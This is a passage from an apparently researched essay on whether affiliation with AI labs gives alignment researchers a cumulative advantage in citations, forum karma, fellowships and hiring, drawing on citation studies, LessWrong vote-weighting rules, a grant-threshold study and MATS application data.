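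If those are natural logarithms, the controls reduce industry papers' citation advantage over academic papers from roughly 30 percent to roughly 20 percent. Hiring well-known researchers and assembling larger teams can therefore explain some of the gap, though apparently less than half of it. But an h-index is a poor measure of the people companies seem most eager to hire. A researcher five years out of graduate school cannot have a high one, however good the work, because papers and citations take time to accumulate. The controls may therefore miss much of the difference between the people companies hire and the people they don't.

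None of this measures whether lab papers are better. Liang and colleagues compared novelty, measured by unusual combinations of references, and found academic teams ahead, so industry's advantage doesn't seem to come from combining ideas in unusual ways. Lab papers could still be more careful, correct or useful. No existing dataset of alignment papers includes an independent judgment of quality, so we can't rule out the simplest explanation, that lab researchers are cited more because they do better work.

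### Models, computing power and useful methods

The timing of the gap suggests that resources matter. Färber and Tampakis summarise earlier research on AI conference papers from 2004 to 2016, which found that company papers did not have significantly higher citation counts than others. In their own data, university papers received fewer citations on average after 2012, and company papers significantly more. During those years AI research came to depend on large datasets and expensive computers, which companies had. Liang and colleagues counted 27 record-setting models from 2022, of which industry teams built 25 and academic teams two. Like many others, they suspect that data and computing power explain much of industry's success, but they did not test this. Companies also began hiring many academic researchers in the same period, so the timing fits the hiring explanation almost as well.

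Access to models may matter even more in alignment than in AI generally. A lab's researchers can study a model before its release, inspect its internal activity and change its training, while an outsider can often only send it text and read the replies. If an unusual experiment on an important model attracts citations, its authors have earned them through the work rather than through a famous name. But access can still contribute to cumulative advantage if early recognition gets someone the job that provides the model for their next paper, because an equally able person without that job could not have done the same work.

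None of the datasets in this section records what computing power or model access each paper needed, so they cannot rule out that lab papers collect more citations because labs have more of both. One partial test would be to compare only papers that study openly available models. Labs would still have more computing power, but they would lose the advantage of studying systems that nobody else can inspect.

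Researchers also cite a paper when they use what it produced. Anyone who trains a model with human feedback may cite the OpenAI paper that made the method popular. Such citations show that the method was useful, but not that readers gave its authors more credit than they would have given others. Strauss and colleagues removed some of this effect by leaving out system cards, the documents in which companies describe the testing of new models. They did not separate citations to a method from citations to a claim, which would require reading the sentences that contain the citations.

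*Industry and Academic Research in Computer Vision* (2021) found that, in research on how computers interpret images, industry papers averaged 23 citations and academic papers 10, and that the availability of code or data did not account for the difference. This result covers only one field, and industry papers could still be cited more because researchers use their methods, since a method can be used even if its code was never released. Academic teams nevertheless wrote 67 of the 100 most influential papers of the decade, as measured by a score that gives more weight to citations from papers that are themselves much cited.

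### Topic, venue and publicity

Companies may work on subjects that are about to become popular. Hagendorff and Meding found that academic papers lagged about two years behind industry papers in mentioning three fashionable concepts, including reinforcement learning. A paper that appears early in a boom can collect citations from researchers who join later, whoever wrote it.

Citation counts also vary with the type of paper. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026) reports that papers on language model safety average about 31 citations if they introduce a benchmark, a standard test for comparing models, and 48 if they don't. A lab that published fewer benchmarks than a university would have a higher average for that reason alone.

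Of the possible explanations, the data come closest to ruling out broad differences in topic. Besides the regression on the top 1 percent, Färber and Tampakis describe an analysis by Klinger and colleagues of about 90,000 AI preprints, in which company papers kept their advantage after controls for topic, year and number of institutions. But even papers in a narrow category such as alignment can address quite different problems, so a closer comparison would match each paper to others with nearly the same content.

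*The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences* (2026) uses matching to study a different question, whether language processing researchers gain citations by publishing at general machine learning conferences. It matches each paper at a general conference with the three papers from the same year at specialist conferences that are most similar in content, based on a numerical representation of each paper. The general-conference papers have about 75 percent more citations. The difference is larger, about 118 percent, between papers by the same author.

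This result shows that two papers by one person on almost the same subject can receive very different numbers of citations, which makes the venue a serious alternative to the employer as an explanation. If labs send more of their papers to general conferences, or promote them to a wider audience, they may gain citations that an author at a specialist venue would not. The result does not establish that the venue alone causes the increase, because authors may send their best work to the conference with the most readers, and papers with similar content can differ in quality.

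Färber and Tampakis also found that AI papers with company authors receive considerably more attention online, measured by a score that counts mentions in news stories, blogs and social media and gives the most weight to news. A well-written announcement from a lab can reach researchers who would otherwise never have come across the paper. This is close to Merton's idea that a famous name makes a finding more visible, though here some of the visibility comes from the lab's communications department. But publicity may not be the cause of the extra citations, since journalists may cover a paper because it is important and researchers may cite it for the same reason.

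Some of the extra citations may come from other companies. Liang and colleagues found that industry teams disproportionately cite papers by other industry teams, while academic teams draw more evenly on both. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) likewise links funding from large technology companies to higher citation impact and greater insularity, although it covers only publicly traded companies, which excludes OpenAI. Lab researchers may cite one another out of habit, or because they work on the same problems with similar models. Counting only citations from outside the labs would show how much of their lead comes from citing one another, but nobody seems to have done this for alignment papers.

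### How much could a lab's name explain?

In the data from Strauss and colleagues, the average company paper has about three and a half times as many citations as the average university paper. In the Howard Hughes study, a major appointment raised citations to the winner's most recent papers by about a third over ten years and had almost no effect on citations to older ones. If a lab's name had about the same effect as a Howard Hughes appointment, it would explain only a small part of that gap.

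It could, however, explain all of the roughly 20 percent advantage that Liang and colleagues found after their controls. The two estimates differ partly because a few very highly cited papers can pull up the average in one, while the other uses logarithms, which give more weight to ordinary papers. They also cover different years. Standing may therefore matter a good deal for a typical lab paper but add little to the citations of the most famous ones, which probably come more from widely used models and methods. This comparison is rough, since biology and alignment differ in many ways and a lab's name could have a larger effect than a prize.

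### A test with papers written before the move

The obvious way to isolate the lab's name is to adapt the Howard Hughes design and track citations to papers that researchers published before they joined a lab. Someone carrying out this test would begin with alignment researchers who joined a lab on a known date and collect what each had published by then. For every paper, they would look for a twin by someone who had not joined one. The twin should come from the same year and the same kind of venue, address nearly the same problem, have a similar number of authors and have received almost the same number of citations each month up to the date of the move. The estimate is then

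*D* = (*M*₁ − *M*₀) − (*T*₁ − *T*₀),

where *M*₀ and *M*₁ are the citations to the mover's paper in the year before and the year after the move, and *T*₀ and *T*₁ are the citations to its twin in the same two years. Suppose both papers received 10 citations in the year before. If the mover's paper then received 25 and the twin 18, *D* would be 7. The twin's extra 8 would be the growth that one could expect without a move.

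This would address several of the rival explanations. Access and computing power could not affect the older papers, and the matching would remove most differences in topic, venue and earlier reputation. But labs presumably hire people whose work they expect to become important, so the papers might have gained citations anyway. Comparing movers with people who declined a lab's offer would help, because the lab had judged both groups worth hiring. New work could also send readers back to an author's older papers, as may have happened with economists after their first article in a top journal. Researchers could reduce this problem by looking at the months immediately after the move, before the newcomer has published anything at the lab. They should also count citations from the lab's own staff separately, since new colleagues will get to know the newcomer's work.

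The nearest existing study, by Jurowetzki and colleagues, matched AI researchers who moved to industry with similar researchers who stayed in universities. The movers' position in the yearly citation rankings rose at first and later declined. *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* similarly reports that researchers' work tends to become less novel and less influential after the move. A company's name evidently doesn't guarantee lasting attention. But both results concern researchers' whole output, including what they wrote in their new jobs, and AI researchers who leave universities permanently for industry publish about 65 percent fewer papers a year. A falling rank could therefore reflect fewer new papers, even if readers paid more attention to the old ones. Both studies also cover AI in general, not alignment specifically.

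As of October 2026, no published study appears to have compared citations to alignment papers before and after their authors joined a lab. The paper-matching method in *The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences* could be adapted to do this by tracking a change of employer instead of a change of venue, but finding enough papers would be harder. The Howard Hughes study had thousands of matched pairs, yet it found the boost mainly in the few hundred from the year before the appointment. The conference tracker lists only 101 safety papers for 2023 and 370 for 2024, and only some of their authors can have later joined a lab. Including preprints would help, but would still leave out most of the forum posts that many newcomers write before they have any affiliation.

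## Who gets read on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum?

Citation counts mostly leave out forum posts, which reach readers differently from papers. LessWrong ranks new posts by votes, and established members' votes count for more. The Alignment Forum, which the same team runs, limits who can post directly. Both arrangements could favour people who are already known there, whether or not they work at a lab.

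### How votes bring readers

Members of LessWrong vote posts and comments up or down, and the total is the item's karma. Members also have karma of their own, the sum of what their posts and comments have received, and the more they have, the more their votes count. An ordinary vote is worth one point, or two from a member with at least 1,000 karma. By holding the button down, a member can cast a strong vote instead. LessWrong's *Vote Strength*, last updated in April 2024, gives this scale:

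| Voter's karma | Strong vote | Voter's karma | Strong vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10,000 | 9 |
| 10 | 2 | 25,000 | 10 |
| 100 | 3 | 50,000 | 11 |
| 250 | 4 | 75,000 | 12 |
| 500 | 5 | 100,000 | 13 |
| 1,000 | 6 | 175,000 | 14 |
| 2,500 | 7 | 250,000 | 15 |
| 5,000 | 8 | 500,000 | 16 |

The LessWrong team wants people who have earned the community's trust to have more influence than new arrivals, so members whose past posts did well have more say over which posts do well next. Authors' votes on their own posts count too. If an author with 25,000 karma and a newcomer each strongly upvote their own post, the first post starts with ten points and the second with one, even if the posts are identical.

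LessWrong orders its latest posts with a formula that the technology site Hacker News also uses:

*score* = *karma* / (*age* + *b*)^*a*,

where *a* and *b* are constants. A post sinks as it ages unless new votes hold it up.

Suppose that *b* is 2 hours, *a* is 1.5, and a post needs a score of at least 0.25 to stay on the front page. These values are illustrative, and the actual threshold would depend on competing posts. A post that quickly collects 12 karma and then nothing more stays up for about 11 hours. One early strong vote from a member with 50 karma would add two points and keep it there for between 12 and 13 hours. The same vote from a member with 10,000 karma would add nine points and keep it there for about 17 hours, six more than with no strong vote. In those six hours, people who would otherwise have missed the post can read and upvote it, and each upvote extends its stay again.

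LessWrong's front page gives posts on rationality and "world modeling" extra karma when it ranks them, a change the team made when posts about AI threatened to crowd out everything else. Unless readers change the settings, alignment posts therefore start at a disadvantage to posts on those subjects, whoever wrote them.

In 2024 the team also changed the default frontpage for logged-in readers. According to *Enriched tab is now the default LW Frontpage experience for logged-in users*, half of the new list comes from the formula and half from a recommendation engine that uses each reader's history of clicks, reading and votes. According to one developer's post, *Thoughts on developing a frontpage Recommendation algorithm for LW*, an early version of the engine raised the click rate by 20 to 30 percent by showing people the posts with the most clickbait-like titles. The team then required the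 engine to take half of its recommendations from posts more than a year old, and another 30 percent from posts between a month and a year old.

This could give an overlooked post by an obscure author a second chance. But the engine learns from clicks and votes, and overlooked posts have few of either, so it could also bring more readers to posts that were already successful. The developers haven't published figures showing which happens more often.

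Moderators can also bring a post to readers' attention without waiting for votes. They review every new post and curate about three a week. Curated posts appear prominently on the site and in an email, which had more than 30,000 subscribers in January 2025, over half of whom typically opened it. Curation can help an unknown author as much as a famous one if the moderators see the post's merit, but it also gives a few people a great deal of influence over what gets read.

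### Who can post on the Alignment Forum

Posts on the Alignment Forum appear automatically on LessWrong, with a symbol marking them as technical alignment work. According to the Alignment Forum's *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, about 50 to 100 members can post there without review and promote other people's work to the forum. The page describes members as researchers at organisations including DeepMind, OpenAI, the Center for Human-Compatible AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and their collaborators.

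Non-members can submit posts to the Alignment Forum, which made this easier in August 2021 and promises a decision within three days. Submissions are visible on LessWrong in the meantime, so rejected authors can still reach its larger audience, but without the Alignment Forum's approval. The administrators mostly invite new members and seldom act on applications, so it helps to be known to the right people.

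In *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards*, a doctoral student in interpretability recalls applying for membership twice in 2020 and never getting a reply. A co-author who was already a member then contacted a moderator he knew. The moderator suggested posting on LessWrong and having the post promoted, but the pair used the co-author's account instead, and the student could not reply to comments on the joint post. The case shows that an author's connections could determine how easily work reached the forum, whatever its quality, though not how often this happened. The forum has since changed its submission process.

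This rule comes closest to giving lab researchers a built-in advantage. But it helps people at the listed non-profits and academic centres just as much, and independent researchers can become members by collaborating with them.

### What one early vote can do

The best evidence on early votes comes from an experiment on another site. In *Social influence bias* (2013), Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor describe working with an unnamed news site similar to Reddit. Over five months they randomly assigned 101,281 new comments to receive one positive vote, one negative vote or none.

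The first person to see a comment with an artificial upvote was 32 percent more likely to vote it up than the first viewer of an untouched comment. Later users did not correct this, and the upvoted comments ended with scores 25 percent higher on average. According to MIT News, they were also 30 percent more likely to reach a very high rating. An artificial downvote also attracted more downvotes, but other users gave enough sympathetic upvotes to cancel them out.

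An early vote could raise the final score by changing readers' opinions or by getting more people to vote, since most votes on the site were positive. Co-author Taylor reports in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* (2013) that both seem to have happened. The altered comments drew more votes, and upvotes made up a larger share of the votes cast by the same groups of users. The team found little sign that an early upvote had merely attracted more generous voters.

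The effect could be larger on LessWrong. The news site did not sort comments by popularity, so the extra vote changed a comment's displayed score but not its position on the page. *Meta*, a LessWrong post about the experiment, points out that the bias should be worse on a forum that sorts by score. LessWrong's vote weights add to this, since one early strong vote can count as much as 16 ordinary votes from newcomers.

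Other differences point the opposite way. The experiment found herding in comments on politics, business, and culture and society, but detected none in comments on economics or information technology. Of these categories, information technology is probably the closest to alignment. Matthew Jackson, an economist at Stanford, asked whether the results might differ because some topics are more subjective. If so, a conceptual essay on alignment might be more open to herding than a report on an experiment.

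In a comment on *LW Update 2018-07-01* (2018), one LessWrong member describes voting to move a comment towards the karma it deserves. If two comments both deserve 10 points and one already has 18, this member might strongly downvote that one and leave the other alone. Enough voters like this would remove an undeserved early lead. Nobody seems to have measured how common the habit is.

The experiment also varied the early vote, not the author, so it cannot show that a famous name attracts votes. It does suggest how a modest status effect might grow. LessWrong members can subscribe to an author and be notified of their new posts. An author with many subscribers will probably get votes sooner, and later readers may then respond to the score and the position on the page, even if they don't care about the name. *Sort forum posts by* makes a similar argument about two equally good posts, one starting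 with 100 karma and the other with one, but it reports no test.

### Do weighted votes reward judgment or insiders?

The EA Forum, where members of the effective altruism movement discuss how to do the most good, uses the same vote scale as LessWrong (EA Forum, *Vote strength*). Its members have argued about the scale for years.

Arepo (2022), in *Revisiting the karma system*, objected that the karma system lets a small group decide what everyone else sees. People with the most karma tend to be the most active and committed members, so they are likely to share the movement's beliefs already, and extra voting power would amplify those beliefs. Arepo had written fewer than a dozen top-level posts but already had a strong vote worth five points, which seemed far too much compared with a beginner's.

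Stefan Schubert replied that he would like the gap to be wider, because he found the views of the best-informed users much more useful than everyone else's. This is the best argument for weighted votes. If experienced members are better judges, giving newcomers' votes equal weight would lose information. But the argument works only if karma measures judgment, and several people in the discussion doubted that it does. One of them, Guy Raveh, thought that long activity on the forum might show that someone knew what other members think, but was a bad guide to how well they understood the world.

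Even Schubert agreed that the system rewards quantity too much. Michael St Jules, who had written the fifth-most comments on the forum, attributed his high rank mainly to his many comments that had each received one or two ordinary votes. He suggested basing voting power partly on the average vote a member receives. Another participant warned that authors would then take fewer risks.

Expertise in one subject is also a poor guide to judgment in another. Arepo saw no reason for a member's reputation in one of the forum's subjects, such as animal welfare, to count in others as different as pandemics. Schubert guessed that people with large votes usually stay out of subjects they don't know. He was open to separate karma for each topic, but unsure whether it would be worth the effort. The Alignment Forum already has something similar, a second score based on its members' votes and shown beside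 the LessWrong one. Whether this score reflects quality any better depends on how well the administrators choose the members.

Strong downvotes worried some members more than strong upvotes. St Jules said that one person with enough karma can anonymously push a new post off the front page before many others have read it. Oliver Habryka, who leads LessWrong, answered that this was rarely a problem there. The site's analytics showed that many of the most active voters use a page listing all posts, where a post with negative karma attracts slightly more attention than one with a low positive score. His figures were for LessWrong, and some EA Forum members said they seldom looked beyond the front page.

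The argument resumed in an April 2025 poll on whether vote power should grow with karma. In *Vote power should scale with karma*, Nick Laing supported the principle but thought the gap was too large when a new user's strong vote counted for two points and an established user's for eight. He had seen a couple of heavy downvotes bury reasonable comments in threads on animal welfare. Another member thought weighted votes helped keep moderation manageable, and usually agreed with the result when a post fell below zero. In *Poll*, someone proposed a compromise in which at most a third of the votes on either side would count as strong in determining whether an item was hidden.

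Most of this debate consists of anecdotes and guesses. In 2022, one participant suggested ranking posts by weighted and by unweighted karma and comparing the results, but noted that people would still need an independent way to judge which ranking was better.

Weighted votes may entrench insiders, but those insiders need not work at labs. A researcher who joins Anthropic with no forum history has a strong vote worth one point, while an independent writer with ten years of popular posts may have one worth ten. Vote weights on LessWrong could therefore reduce a lab's advantage, unless the people with the most karma also tend to favour labs or work at them.

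### Do posts from labs get more karma?

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have compared the karma of lab-affiliated authors with that of other alignment writers, or estimated how much an author's reputation adds to a post's score. Some of the data would be easy to get, because LessWrong has a public interface for downloading posts and displays each post's author, date, karma and number of votes. Researchers would also have to establish where each author worked when the post appeared, which would be hard for pseudonymous writers.

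Simply comparing averages would have the same problems as the citation counts. Following authors as they join a lab would help, but the Howard Hughes design relies on attention to older work. The front page drops posts as they age, and LessWrong's developers report that people vote much less on old ones. Clicks on the older posts that the recommendation engine shows might be a better measure, if the team released the data.

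LessWrong's staff could run a cleaner test. They have already assigned readers to random groups to try out the recommendation engine. They could hide authors' names from a random group for each post's first day, then compare how often the two groups open the post. This would measure whether a name attracts readers. Comparing how often those who open the post vote for it would measure whether the name changes their judgment. Researchers could then check whether the differences were larger for lab employees than for independent authors with similar karma.

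LessWrong evidently doesn't defer to labs in general, which is some evidence against a simple lab advantage. Its moderators have curated posts that criticise labs, and Stephen Casper, an interpretability researcher, used the forum to attack how Anthropic publicised its research. But a critical post can draw more attention to a lab's work, and the critic may have chosen that work because it was already widely discussed.

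The annual LessWrong Review offers a better check. Every December since 2019, members have nominated posts from the previous calendar year, reviewed them and voted on which have held up. By then the posts are roughly one to two years old, and the front-page formula no longer affects who sees them. If a lab's name inflated the early karma of its researchers' posts, those posts should do worse in the Review than other posts with the same karma. Nobody seems to have published this comparison either. It would probably understate any bias, because members can nominate only posts they remember, which again puts posts that few people saw at the time at a disadvantage.

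### Promotion on X and in the press

Readers also reach alignment research through X, newsletters and the news. A lab can announce a paper from an account with a very large following, and its researchers often add threads explaining the result. An independent author usually has only a personal account, although some have large audiences. This publicity could send people to a forum post in its first few hours, when extra votes matter most.

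Experiments in other fields have had mixed results on whether online attention leads to citations. A group of thoracic surgeons promoted randomly chosen papers on Twitter, and these gained more citations over the next year than the papers they left out. Eleven scientists with active accounts later tried something similar and found no clear difference in citations after three years, although their tweets did increase downloads. In AI, papers shared by two popular accounts had two to three times the median citations of similar papers. But the account holders chose what to share, and may have picked papers that would have done well anyway.

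A lab could test how an announcement from its main account affects attention to its alignment papers by announcing a random selection of them first and the rest a few months later. This would separate the effect of the announcement from the quality of the paper, but it would not show what the same announcement would do for someone outside the lab.

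## Do hiring, fellowships and grants build on earlier recognition?

An early success is more likely to shape a career if it brings money, colleagues or equipment, because votes and citations do not pay for research. In alignment, the route often starts when an established researcher notices a paper or forum post and becomes its author's mentor in a fellowship, which pays for computing time and supplies co-authors. The resulting paper helps the author get a job at a lab or a non-profit, where better resources make it easier to write another paper that gets noticed.

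Dutch research grants provide the best-known test of whether early success causes later success or talented people would have succeeded anyway.

### Just above and just below the funding line

The Dutch research council offers recent PhDs an early-career grant of €250,000. Reviewers score the proposals, and everyone above a funding line wins. Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, compared the two lowest-ranked winners in each competition with the two highest-ranked losers. Luck largely decided who won among applicants with such close scores, so any later difference between the two groups probably came from the grant.

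Twenty-six percent of the narrow winners later won a mid-career grant, worth up to €800,000, compared with 10 percent of the narrow losers. Over eight years, not counting the first grant, the winners received on average more than twice as much funding as the losers, a difference of about €180,000. By 2018, 28 percent of the winners were full professors, compared with 19 percent of the losers. Applicants in neighbouring positions elsewhere in the ranking did not differ in their later funding, which is good evidence that the grant, rather than ability, caused the gap.

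Bol and colleagues found that winning the first grant did not raise an applicant's publications, citations or h-index. This is evidence against the idea that the first grant paid for better research, which then won the second. The earlier award may have impressed reviewers, or the money may have given winners time to write stronger proposals. The data could not separate these two explanations.

The losers were also less likely to try again. Only 40 percent of them applied for the mid-career grant, compared with 59 percent of the winners, and departures from academia or the country did not explain the difference. Bol and colleagues attribute a "substantial portion" of the gap in mid-career grants to this lower application rate, but give no figure.

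Their percentages suggest, as a rough estimate, that not applying again accounts for between 30 percent and half of the 16-point gap in mid-career grants between winners and losers. Among those who applied, about 44 percent of the winners and 25 percent of the losers succeeded. If the losers had applied as often as the winners and still succeeded 25 percent of the time, about 15 percent of them would have won a mid-career grant, narrowing the gap by about 5 points. If instead the winners had applied only as often as the losers, about 18 percent of them would have won, narrowing it by about 8 points. The estimate assumes that the people who didn't apply would have done as well as those who did, but they may not have applied because they expected to do worse.

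A later replication on fourteen programmes in Europe and North America suggests that the Dutch effect was unusually large. Near the funding line, 20 percent of winners and 18 percent of losers won later funding, a difference that could be due to chance. A statistical model of all 109,624 applications found a Matthew effect, but it came mainly from winners applying more often, and reviewers did not consistently favour them. In British medical research, *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* reports that winning an early grant raised later research income but not other outputs, except that women who won gained more citations than women who did not.

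Discouragement may therefore matter as much as the winners' reputation, at least in grant competitions. To reduce it, Bol and colleagues suggest telling unsuccessful applicants how close they came to winning, which a funder could do with little effort.

### What a prestigious workplace adds

Hiring is harder to study because universities do not publish ranked lists of candidates with a cutoff. *Quantifying hierarchy and dynamics in US faculty hiring and retention* (Wapman, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) examined tenure-track faculty employed from 2011 to 2020 at all PhD-granting American universities, and found stark inequalities in how many of them each university had trained. The same pattern appears in computer science, where 78 percent of faculty at the top 25 institutions had earned their doctorates at one of those 25, according to *Author Growth Outstrips Publication Growth in Computer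 Science* (2019).

The 78 percent figure is consistent with three explanations. Good departments might choose the best students and later the best job candidates. They might instead make their students better researchers, or hire people for the name on the diploma.

Zhang and colleagues (2022), as described in *Young Male and Female Scientists* (2023), analysed productivity data on 78,000 faculty in 25 disciplines and compared 778 who had moved in mid-career. They paired movers so that one went to a university with more funded labour, such as doctoral students and postdocs in paid positions, and the other to a university with less. They concluded that faculty at prestigious universities publish more because they have more of this labour and so run larger groups.

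Researchers' environment seems to affect their productivity, though selection also plays a part. *The misleading narrative of the canonical faculty productivity trajectory* (2016) reports that computer scientists at top-ranked institutions publish more from the start and that their output grows faster. They also seem to move into leading research groups sooner, which the paper attributes partly to the institution's support and partly to whom it selects.

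A lab could help its researchers in a similar way, by giving them computing power, engineers and unreleased models instead of doctoral students. But that help would have to affect the kind of papers they write rather than their number, since AI researchers who move permanently to industry publish far fewer papers than before.

### Where fellowship graduates go

MATS, the fellowship programme that led more conference safety papers than any lab, is the largest source of data on how people enter the field. Its fellows work with a mentor for twelve weeks, and in summer 2026 each received a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing. MATS reports 446 fellows over four years and more than 150 papers with over 7,400 citations. It says about 80 percent of its alumni now work directly in AI safety or security and around 10 percent have co-founded startups in the field.

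Many of the mentors come from labs, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Others work at the UK AI Security Institute or at non-profits such as Redwood Research. MATS reports that prospective mentors applied and that twelve advisers experienced in the field, some of them from labs' safety teams, reviewed the applications. Established researchers therefore help decide who becomes a mentor as well as whom the mentors take on.

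In *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024), 78 percent of respondents described their work as alignment research, but only 72 people, 46 percent of the alumni, had replied. The share among all alumni would be about 36 percent if none of the others worked on alignment and about 90 percent if all of them did. The true share is probably somewhere between, and people who left the field have less reason to fill in the survey.

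A newer survey, from the third quarter of 2025, asked alumni what they credited for MATS's effect on their careers. Among 123 respondents, 32 named better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. MATS concludes that connections and validation mattered more than skills, but skills were the most common single answer, and the conclusion holds only if the other answers are added together. The survey's employer figures are unreliable. According to these figures, all 18 respondents from one cohort work at frontier labs and 94 percent work at AI safety organisations, which is possible only if the two categories overlap almost completely.

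Anthropic runs its own fellowship, in which fellows choose a project proposed by its researchers and work on it for four months with about $15,000 of computing a month. Anthropic reports that more than 200 people have taken part since early 2025, that over 65 percent have published work from the fellowship and that over 35 percent of past cohorts joined the company full-time. The fellows' papers include a widely noticed study of subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through data that seem unrelated to the trait.

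From the start, Anthropic wanted every fellow to finish with a paper as first or joint first author. According to Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*, the first cohort had places for 10 to 15 people, and more than 80 percent of them produced papers. In a cohort that small, one person more or less changes the figure by 7 to 10 percentage points.

A fellow at Anthropic can therefore turn recognition into resources within a few months, getting a research question, a supervisor, computing power and a publication from the company that may later offer them a job. The fellowship need not favour people who are already known, since Anthropic says applicants don't need a PhD or published papers. But Anthropic doesn't publish the earlier records of the fellows it admits, so outsiders can't check how often it picks people who weren't already known.

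### Whom do safety organisations hire?

As of October 2026, no lab appears to have published how many safety researchers it hired and where they came from. The most direct evidence comes from 23 interviews that MATS held in late 2025 with hiring managers, research leads and funders. They learned more from having worked with a candidate, or from a trusted colleague's strong endorsement, than from credentials, interviews or even publications.

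Their reason was that safety organisations have few senior researchers who can supervise newcomers, so a bad hire is expensive and the organisations look for people who need little supervision. A reference from a professor they don't know is nearly useless to them because, as one person complained, "every professor says their students are brilliant". Labs also give their existing engineers many of the jobs that involve putting safety research into products.

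These are impressions from interviews. If they are accurate, recognition affects hiring mostly through personal acquaintance, and a researcher with many citations but no contacts might do worse than one with few citations and a well-connected mentor. That differs from the effect Merton described, in which strangers respond to a famous name. It could still produce cumulative advantage, because people get a trusted colleague's endorsement by first getting a position working with that colleague.

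About 2,200 people applied for MATS's summer 2026 programme. Language models scored the applications, mentors ranked the candidates they wanted, and about 120 people received offers. According to MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*, mentors ranked 19.6 percent of applicants with a referee from an AI safety organisation and 7.2 percent of those without one. The gap was smaller for referees from academic AI research, at 11.3 percent against 7.1 percent.

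Applicants with a referee in the field have usually worked in it, so they may be better prepared. MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* partly checks this using mentors' ratings of fellows' work in an earlier cohort. The 32 fellows who had a referee from a safety organisation averaged 7.65 on a scale of about ten, and the 54 who did not averaged 7.31. Knowing whether a fellow had such a referee did not improve predictions of mentors' ratings based on the reviewers' scores.

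Well-connected applicants did slightly better than others once admitted. This is some evidence against favouritism, because they should have done worse if mentors had set a lower bar for them. But the sample is small, and the ratings come from mentors, who may be influenced by the same connections. MATS (2026) also found that mentors' ratings for skill, research execution, safety knowledge and commitment to the mission were correlated, as they would be if each mentor had based all four on one general impression.

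Applications were weak predictors of who would do well. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* found that they explained between 8 and 34 percent of the variation in mentors' ratings, depending on the cohort. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* found that an earlier publication record was the most consistent predictor of publishing after the programme, which would be expected whether ability or past advantage drives success. Luck therefore probably helps decide which of the stronger candidates get a place, much as it did near the Dutch funding line.

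Persistence also seems to help. In MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, mentors ranked 15.2 percent of applicants who had applied before and 6.2 percent of first-timers. Returning applicants may have improved, or weaker applicants may not have reapplied. MATS has not reported how many rejected applicants gave up, so we can't tell whether discouragement does as much harm here as it did in the Netherlands.

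### Who writes papers with whom

Co-authorship also gives some evidence of how people come to work with the labs. Doctoral students in social science mapped co-authorship across 200 AI safety papers from 2015 to 2025, covering 1,815 people at 363 institutions, and asked LessWrong readers to check the sample. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had the most papers in the sample. But they ranked well below elite universities on a measure of collaboration that gives more weight to well-connected partners, and the students called the labs' research insular.

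People with several affiliations make up less than 10 percent of authors but more than 60 percent of the quarter who most often link other people through the shortest chains of co-authors. Most had changed employer in mid-career, and few were students who took a job in industry after their first papers.

Some of this follows from how the network is built. An author with only one paper in the sample lies on no such chain, because that paper's authors are all linked to each other directly. That author also has little chance to show a second affiliation. People with several papers will tend to lie on these chains and to show more than one affiliation, even if moving between institutions does nothing for their position in the network. Comparing authors with the same number of papers would show how much of the association remains.

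Commenters on LessWrong objected mainly to the sample. The students had started from landmark papers and added others from social media, the forums and four expert reading lists, to capture what practitioners regard as the canon. One commenter said that 200 papers was a narrow sample, and that the choice of lists shaped the result and should be stated explicitly. Another pointed out that MATS alone had contributed to about 185 papers, and estimated that including everything from the fellowship programmes would bring the total to 400 or 500.

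The second objection also affects the finding about universities. Fellowship programmes borrow mentors from labs and universities, and a fellow may list a graduate school as their affiliation while working with a lab researcher. The resulting paper makes the university look central and hides the lab's role. The students accepted that this could be a problem and planned to check how common it was. They defended choosing papers by hand, arguing that keyword searches might give a distorted picture of a field with so many kinds of participant.

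A sample of canonical papers is also poorly suited to studying cumulative advantage because it leaves out work that nobody noticed, and so most of the people whose careers stalled for lack of recognition. The network can show how successful authors are connected, but not whether the connections made them successful.

### Would they have got the jobs anyway?

People with links to labs clearly get jobs at labs. More than a third of Anthropic's past fellows work or have worked there. Nobody has measured how often equally able people without such links get hired. Anthropic has not published what became of the many applicants it rejected, some of whom were presumably about as good as the weakest fellows it accepted.

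Labs also tend to hire people who are already prominent, as the studies of AI researchers leaving universities suggest. A prominent researcher is likely to know people at labs, to have written with them and to be good at the work, so comparing the hiring rates of connected and unconnected researchers would mix the effects of all three. The 35 percent figure is also ambiguous. A four-month project lets the company see how someone works, so one would expect a high hiring rate whether Anthropic was learning who is good or mentors preferred people they had come to like.

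MATS could come closest to an answer by copying the Dutch design. It put about 63 applicants on a waiting list for summer 2026, and it could compare their later jobs with those of the 63 or so who only just received offers. Even if the gap were as large as the one in Dutch mid-career grants, 26 percent against 10, one cohort would barely be enough to detect it, so MATS would need several. It would also have to group people by the first decision, since some on the waiting list will get places later or join another programme.

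To measure the effect of the lab link itself, rather than of the fellowship, MATS could compare applicants who had offers from both a lab mentor and a non-profit mentor, according to which they chose. Applicants who want to work at a lab will probably pick the lab mentor, which would bias the comparison. Assigning applicants who have no preference by coin toss would remove this bias, though there may be few of them.

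## Who got the credit when alignment researchers repeated earlier work?

Many newcomers to alignment research learn the field's history from a mentor or an introductory guide. If the guide leaves out earlier work, the people who did that work lose credit, even if readers don't favour famous names. Publication dates are usually enough to establish who came first, but not whether two pieces of work are the same.

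Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by its internal computations, has prompted many complaints that researchers repeat earlier work without crediting it. Learning from human preferences, part of the method that turned language models into chatbots, also has a longer history than its users usually mention.

### Two communities studying the same models

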